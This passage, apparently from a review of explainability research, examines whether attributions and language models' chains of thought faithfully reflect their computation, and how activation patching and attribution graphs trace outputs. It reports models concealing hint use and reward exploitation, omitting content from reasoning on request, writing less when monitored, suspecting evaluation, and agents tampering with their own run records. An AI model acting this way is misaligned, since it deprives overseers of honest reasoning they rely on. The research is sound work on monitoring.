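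The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires that the input can vary continuously around the applicant and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must also include the altered ones, which is true of reasonably large neural networks. The proof gives a worst-case result, meaning that for any rule that turns attributions into verdicts, there are models on which the rule does no better than chance.

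Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods are more reliable on trained networks than on the models in a proof. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with how the outputs changed when they varied the inputs. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at identifying which direction to change an input and which inputs the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was near chance.

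Some methods still work despite the theorem. Attributions recover a linear model correctly, which is why the interventional calculation worked for the loan model. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and anyone with a specific question about a model can test it directly by running the model many times. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a 5% change to any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that are this sensitive, with no false alarms.

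### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead, so the explanation of a black box that is still needed must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person facing a decision doesn't know whether their case is one of them.

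A model that imitates another can also match its outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may well not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The income story about the loan model contains the same sort of mistake. Rudin suggests calling imitation models "summaries of predictions".

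The argument that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that imitate the whole model, and some don't. "The score depends on the postcode and not on income" is incomplete, since nobody could calculate a score from it, but it is true of the loan model for every applicant. A true explanation therefore doesn't have to reproduce the model's outputs, and the COMPAS case shows that reproducing them isn't enough to make an explanation true.

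Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs. A lender could probably follow the advice, but nobody has found a short list of rules that does what a language model does.

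Concept bottleneck models are meant to extend the remedy to images. They first estimate concepts that experts have named and labelled, then compute the answer from those concepts alone. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Koh and colleagues on knee X-rays, in which predictions of arthritis improved significantly after experts corrected the model. It also notes that these curated concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

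The bottleneck may also let through more than its labels suggest, a problem known as information leakage. Suppose a loan model has a single concept, "high income", expressed as a number c between 0 and 1, and that its training has produced

c = 0.9 + 0.01x₂ and y = 200(c − 0.9)

for applicants whose incomes really are high. An applicant with a postcode score of 1 gets c = 0.91, and one with a postcode score of 5 gets c = 0.95. The model appears correctly confident that both have high incomes. But their scores are 2 and 10, because the second decimal place carries the postcode. An expert who helpfully set the concept to exactly 1 would give both applicants a score of 20. Rounding c to yes or no before the last step would stop this particular leak, since the two applicants would then look identical to the final formula.

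### Which test decides?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures of faithfulness can each rank a different explanation highest, so measuring faithfulness may not settle such disputes. The paper constructs a model with four inputs and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing each input alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The paper compares three explanations of this output, each listing its two highest-rated inputs.

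| Inputs named | Error in predicting single removals (low is better) | Drop when only the named inputs remain (low is better) | Drop when the named inputs go (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The measures disagree here, even with no measurement error and the whole model visible, because the inputs interact, so an input's effect depends on which others are present. Shanklin and colleagues reviewed eight published measures and concluded that all of them test whether an explanation makes a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but that they are based on different readings of what the explanation claims. A list of important inputs might mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list doesn't show which.

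This seems to give attribution methods a sound defence. Both Shapley calculations for the loan model correctly answer different questions. The interventional one gives the postcode's share of the gain when inputs vary independently, and the observational one gives income's share of the information about the score. The error comes from reading either number as the answer to some other question. But the defence requires whoever publishes the number to state the question and show that it is the one the reader needs answered. It also considers only inputs and outputs, which cannot distinguish the loan model with one internal state from the one with two.

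American lenders must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues show how hard it can be to choose the question such an explanation should answer. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved one. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to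 check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but make others wrong. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both factors are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither as a reason.

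## Do models' stated reasons match what drives their answers?

Unlike the loan model, a language model can give fluent reasons for its answer. These reasons are easy to ask for, so people often take them as the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that about a quarter treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

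Researchers can test stated reasons without looking inside the model. They change the prompt or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or they check whether the reasons help predict what the model does next.

### Why a convincing reason is weak evidence

Developers train a language model to continue human writing, which is full of people giving reasons. They then usually train it to produce responses preferred by human raters, or by other models acting as raters. The raters see the response but not the activations that produced it, so a false account of the computation gets the same reward as an equally well-written true one.

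It's possible to write an acceptable reason for an answer without knowing what caused it. Anyone with some medical knowledge can look at a patient's record and write a sensible justification for a diagnosis of heart disease, however the diagnosis was reached. A language model trained on medical text can do the same, whether or not the reason it gives affected its answer. A convincing reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused the answer.

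Suppose a model's explanation is convincing 95% of the time when its stated reason is the real one, and 90% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at 50% confidence that the stated reason is real should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, after reading a convincing explanation.

This argument shows only that finding an explanation sensible does not establish whether it is true. The stated reasons may still be accurate. Training that rewards one thing often produces another as a side effect, and true reports may be the easiest way to stay consistent across many questions. Developers can also reward accurate self-reports directly. When a model writes its reasoning before answering, training can reward reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text has some use apart from pleasing its readers.

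### A human precedent

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it mattered when asked directly.

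Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation explain their choice by applying a general theory about why somebody would choose that way, not by observing the cause. As evidence, they pointed out that outside observers given only a description of the situation tended to name the same causes as the participants.

Both people and language models can give a fluent reason for a choice without access to its cause, and in both cases researchers expose the gap by varying the suspected cause. But the analogy fails in at least three ways. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. A model that explains an answer in the same conversation can also draw on its earlier activations through attention, though nothing guarantees that it uses the relevant information. And researchers can rerun a model on the same question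 with the suspected cause removed, which they can't do with a shopper who has already chosen. The stocking study is therefore a good reason to test models, but it isn't evidence of what those tests will find.

### The hint test

The standard test resembles the stocking experiment. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. If hints change 200 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, it scores 25%.

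Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

These models are now long out of date. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints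 for reward, they mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time, as the argument from training would suggest.

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. The rates also varied considerably with the kind of hint. The table leaves out one of the six kinds, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

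| What the hint told the model | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

So the chains of thought mentioned rule-breaking more often than social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low acknowledgement rate for one type of hint is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another.

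The higher 2026 numbers do not establish progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge makes a large difference. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements in 69.7% of the cases, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found them in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. In some cases without an acknowledgement, the hint may not have caused the model to change its answer. Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model close to undecided could have switched for some other reason.

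Young also compared the chains with the final responses, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, and a short reply without reasons would produce the same gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final response will miss most of the acknowledgements.

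### Cues that arrive through a tool

Real influences on a model's answer are rarely as obvious as an announcement from a Stanford professor. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler ones on fifteen open-weight models. In one scenario, the model gets a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's politics. That information comes either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model has to infer the user's leaning.

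A chain of thought passed this test only if it included a decision to tailor the answer to the user; mentioning the user's politics was not enough. On all fifteen models, chains included this decision less often when the user's political leaning came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

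The second figure is a little misleading, because OLMo rarely followed preferences that came through a tool at all. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an answer silently follows the preference, as a share of all the cases with a cue:

silent following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose chains record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their chains record the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow it silently. By this measure, the gap between tool and message shrinks to between 3 and 21 points, but it has the same direction on every model.

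Some of this gap may be coincidence, because each preference has only two sides and an answer can match the user's by accident. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. Still, only 43% to 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition, and the lowest figure was for inferred preferences that came through a tool. If accidental matches make up a larger share of the matches there, more of those chains of thought had no decision to record.

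Telling models in the system prompt to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer had limited success. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A hint test checks what a model's reasoning mentions, but not whether the reasoning affected its answer. If a model answers 8 and then writes a paragraph about spiders, deleting the paragraph cannot change the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer may depend on it. Researchers test this by editing the chain and letting the model continue from there.

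In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited Claude models' chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps. They found, as Young reports, that how much the answers depended on the text varied substantially from task to task. An example from Barez and colleagues shows how to interpret such edits. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and its chain of thought calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds up the sides to get 30 cm.

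| Edit to the chain | Answer if it depends on the text | Answer if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Third side changed from 13 to 16 | 33 | 30 |
| Chain cut off before the third side | Probably wrong | 30 |

An answer of 33 shows that the model used the written number. An answer of 30 after the same edit is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain or may have used it and corrected the error. Barez and colleagues describe models doing something similar without any outside edit. In one chain, the model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 a few lines later without comment and reaches the right answer. At least in that run, something besides the written steps must have contributed to the answer.

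Barez and colleagues turn the idea into a rule that a statement in the chain was irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. This rule seems too strict when a model has two sufficient reasons, since negating either one leaves the other in place. The lender's notice had the same problem with a penalty that applied if either of two factors was bad.

Cutting a chain short raises another problem, because extra text can help a model regardless of its content. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of experiments from September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with instructions to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were irrelevant to the problems but gave the model more positions at which to compute. If accuracy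 falls when a researcher removes half a chain, losing those positions may be partly responsible. Changing the text's content while keeping its length avoids this confusion.

Even a chain that the answer depends on can leave out the real cause. Suppose someone adds to the triangle question the false statement 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32, without mentioning where the number came from. A researcher who changed that step to 35 might well get 35 as the answer, which would show that the answer depends on the chain. But the error came from the prompt, and an engineer reading the chain would conclude that the model is bad at addition. Barez and colleagues therefore also require a faithful chain to be complete, meaning that it discloses all the relevant causes.

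### Can an observer predict a model from its reasons?

The best evidence for the faithfulness of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that hint tests depend on models falling for hints, which stronger models do less and less, so there will eventually be nothing to measure. (Young's hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, so open-weight models had not reached that point in early 2026.) Their alternative assumes that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers in similar cases.

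One of their questions asks whether a patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees this answer and the record of a second patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then ask the first model about the second patient to see which predictions were right. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

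gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An observer whose accuracy improves from 70% to 80% has removed 10 of its 30 points of error, so the gain is 33%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Five language models served as observers. Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with average gains between 11% and 36.5%. The gains varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes. The results held up when observers read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

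The explanations also failed badly in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, with all five observers predicting wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

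Mayne and colleagues found little sign across the datasets that models were hiding biases, although this case looks like an example. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words. This evidence counts against the stronger claim that training teaches models to conceal unwelcome reasons, at least when the task gives them no incentive to.

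### Does predictive help amount to faithfulness?

Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve some goal. Predicting a model is one such goal, so the gain in prediction measures utility directly. How much faithfulness one can infer from that gain is an open question.

The inference can fail, because the false income explanation for the loan model would still let an observer predict every score in the lender's old records. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data to keep them realistic, but if two inputs always change together in that data, it can't show which one drives the model's answers.

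A comparison in the same paper is more informative. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The outside model had no access to whatever produced the first model's answer, so any help its explanation gave must have come from general knowledge. It gave a lot of help:

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from an outside model's |
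|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could name the shoppers' reasons. Most of the main result is therefore compatible with models writing plausible reasons from general knowledge.

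The remaining tenth still needs explaining, because it appeared in every family, even when the outside model was the stronger one. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but another explanation assumes less. A model that tends to give cholesterol a lot of weight might tend both to diagnose by cholesterol and to write about it, even if what it writes draws on nothing that happened during this particular diagnosis. Its stated reasons would then be informative about its general habits. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to know what the model will do with the next patient, but not for one who wants to know which internal state to repair, since even perfect prediction cannot distinguish the loan model with one internal state from the one with two.

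The positive and negative results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues measured average performance on ordinary questions, where a model's real criteria are mostly the ones a sensible person would name, whereas hint tests are designed to detect influences that such a person would not name. A model could do well on ordinary questions but badly on hint tests, which usually matter more to an auditor. Mayne and colleagues themselves say that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

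### Models that write less down

Hint tests and edits to the chain of thought both need a model to write out its reasoning, and by late 2026 the strongest models could do much more without writing any. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this by how long humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time when it has to answer immediately. The result was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra.

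That range depends on assuming that Astra would always fail tasks of 2 to 96 hours. Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tasks gave an implausible two and a half hours. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes only after the addition of ten imaginary benchmarks made up of those longer tasks. But the raw scores don't depend on this assumption. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 39% and Astra 77%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 got 1% and Astra 55%. Astra still solved only 31% of the sudokus.

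The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), similarly concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve, without writing out steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model it had tested earlier could do this with problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

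OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to ordinary progress. The first stage of training aims to make models better at predicting text, and models that do this better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had already warned in September against a race in that direction.

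A model that can solve a problem without writing may not do so in ordinary use, and Astra was explicitly told to answer at once. Still, the results weaken an argument for trusting chains of thought on hard problems. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, its chain must be contributing something, even if it leaves things out. For Astra, that argument no longer covers many problems that take a person about 15 minutes. It still covers longer work, where there is some evidence that chains remain informative. 凤凰网科技 also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their written reasoning remained transparent.

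Newer models also make the tests harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored, though Gema and colleagues saw only small changes when they told their open-weight models something similar. A planted hint is fairly easy to recognise as a test, so a good score from a model like Mythos 5.2 may reflect what it writes when it suspects it is being tested.

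## How is an output traced through a model's internal states?

A model computes activations at every layer even when it writes down none of its reasoning, and anyone who can run its weights can record and change those activations. Researchers usually trace an output in three stages. They first read what information the activations hold, then intervene on them to find out what the output depends on, and finally work out how the parts it depends on affect one another.

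### Reading information off an activation

The usual tool for reading is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from an activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of singular and plural subjects. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, saves the activation h at one layer each time, and fits

p = σ(w · h + b)

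where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Researchers call this probe linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. If it does well on new sentences, the activation holds the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of this information.

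If the loan model had another internal state, d = ReLU(x₁), that no later step used, for example, a probe on d would recover every applicant's income exactly, but setting d to zero would not change any score. Even a probe on the state that the model does use could be misleading, because that state, a, equals income throughout the lender's old records.

A failed probe also proves little. Suppose two numbers in the activation always have the same sign when the subject is plural and opposite signs when it is singular. Together they show whether the subject is singular or plural, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two cases.

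Some readouts, such as the Jacobian lens, need no labelled examples. The lens found "spider" in the model's internal states when the model answered 8. But finding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it, so the Anthropic team had to replace "spider" with "ant" to show that the model was using "spider" to reach its answer.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

In the loan example, we intervened by setting an internal state to zero. This test is imprecise in a language model, because one activation may encode that the text is in English, that it states a landmark's location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all of these facts at once, whereas activation patching changes one and keeps the others. The procedure below follows *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) and uses the same landmarks.

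1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations. The model answers "Rome".
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in". The model answers "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the saved activation from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation continue as normal.
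4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

A single patch therefore takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026), a version of the method for non-experts, puts it. (A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.) Researchers often measure the output by its logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", and compare the three runs:

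recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A result of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a result of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovered effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

That figure depends on the scale of measurement. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, these logit differences would give "Rome" a probability of 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% in the patched run. Putting the probabilities into the same formula gives 0.93, so someone could truthfully report the same patch as recovering three quarters of the effect or nearly all of it.

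One patch tests one place, so researchers usually sweep across many. The next table continues the invented example.

| Position patched | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark's name | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| The last word, "in" | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

In the early layers, what distinguishes the two prompts sits at the landmark's name. By layer 25 it has reached the last word, where the model produces its answer. A researcher would then look for the attention heads that moved it. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and can look at different positions.)

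### What a patch can miss

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Anything that works the same way for the Louvre and the Colosseum, such as whatever makes the model answer with a place name, will show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda would instead pair the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model stores the language of the text. They would pair "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" to find what decides which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

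The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary for it.

| How C works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Spoil A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
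| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. The case in the bottom row occurs in real models, where some attention heads do little until another head fails, and then do part of what it did. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that adds 10 to the right answer's logit would appear to add only 3.

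*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one place at a time can miss. Let u and v be the amounts by which patches move two internal states. A cubic formula for the output can contain ten kinds of term: a constant, u, v, u², uv, v², u³, u²v, uv² and v³. If a researcher moves only one state, the three terms that contain both u and v (30% of the total) stay at zero, so no such experiment can detect them. With five states, the share rises to 40 of 56 terms, or 71.4%. These figures hold for idealised connections that only add weighted inputs and a constant, and other operations hide different interactions. Patching both states together would reveal the missing terms but would take many more runs.

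The number of runs that patching requires is a problem even for a mid-sized open model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each MLP, so patching every neuron separately at every position of a ten-token prompt would take more than 4.5 million runs. Researchers therefore start with whole layers and then move to smaller parts, or use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

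A patch also affects everything downstream of it, so it does not show which part acted on which. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen target. It can show whether a head acts on the output through a neuron or acts on it directly while the neuron only amplifies the signal. But doing this for every pair of parts in a model would take even longer.

### Replacing the MLPs with readable parts

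An attribution graph maps all these connections for one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the version that most later work builds on or disputes. They first needed units that a person could name, because whole layers do too many jobs and single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

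The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder, which has far more units than the MLP it imitates. Training rewards it for reproducing the MLP's output and penalises it for having many units active at once. The few units that are active for a given token are the features. Earlier tools called sparse autoencoders also produce features, but they only re-describe an activation at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates the step from the MLP's input to its output, which is the part of the computation a trace has to explain.

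Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, which works as follows:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, and aˡ lists the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The second line estimates the MLP's output at layer l by adding contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers. A feature at layer 3 can therefore write directly to layer 3 and every later layer.

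Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another in turn. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The risk is that if the original model passes the signal from layer to layer, the graph will not show it.

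The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. The team also tested an 18-layer research model by replacing its MLPs with a transcoder of this kind. The modified model chose the same top token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's answers without further correction.

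### Frozen attention and error nodes

For each prompt they want to explain, Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected copy called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they correct the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output by adding the difference between the real output and the estimate. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. On that one prompt, the corrected copy reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

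The graph's error nodes hold the added differences. They represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture, so nobody can label them. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

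Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple. A model normally computes these patterns by multiplying activations together and rescaling the results, so the contributions of separate features do not just add up. With the patterns fixed, attention only copies information from one position to another in set proportions. The transcoder has already dealt with the nonlinear step inside the MLPs. The direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

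edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight combines every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention, and is fixed for this prompt. Across prompts, only the part that runs through attention changes, because it depends on the attention pattern.

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. The following numbers are invented, for a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Austin":

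| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

The feature's total of 3.5 is above its threshold of 1, so the feature is active. The graph also lets us predict that the total will fall to 1.5 if we switch off the "Texas" feature and the other two sources stay the same.

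Frozen attention has a serious limitation, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the more interesting step, which is that attention selected "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph leads back to the letter B but does not show how the model found that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

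### Cutting the graph down to size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the software takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and divides them by their total, so that they sum to 1. In the table above, "Texas" supplies 2.0 of the 3.5, or 57%. If "say Austin" in turn supplies 60% of the input to the final answer, the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.57 × 0.6, or about 34%. If A is the matrix of all these shares, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

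B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

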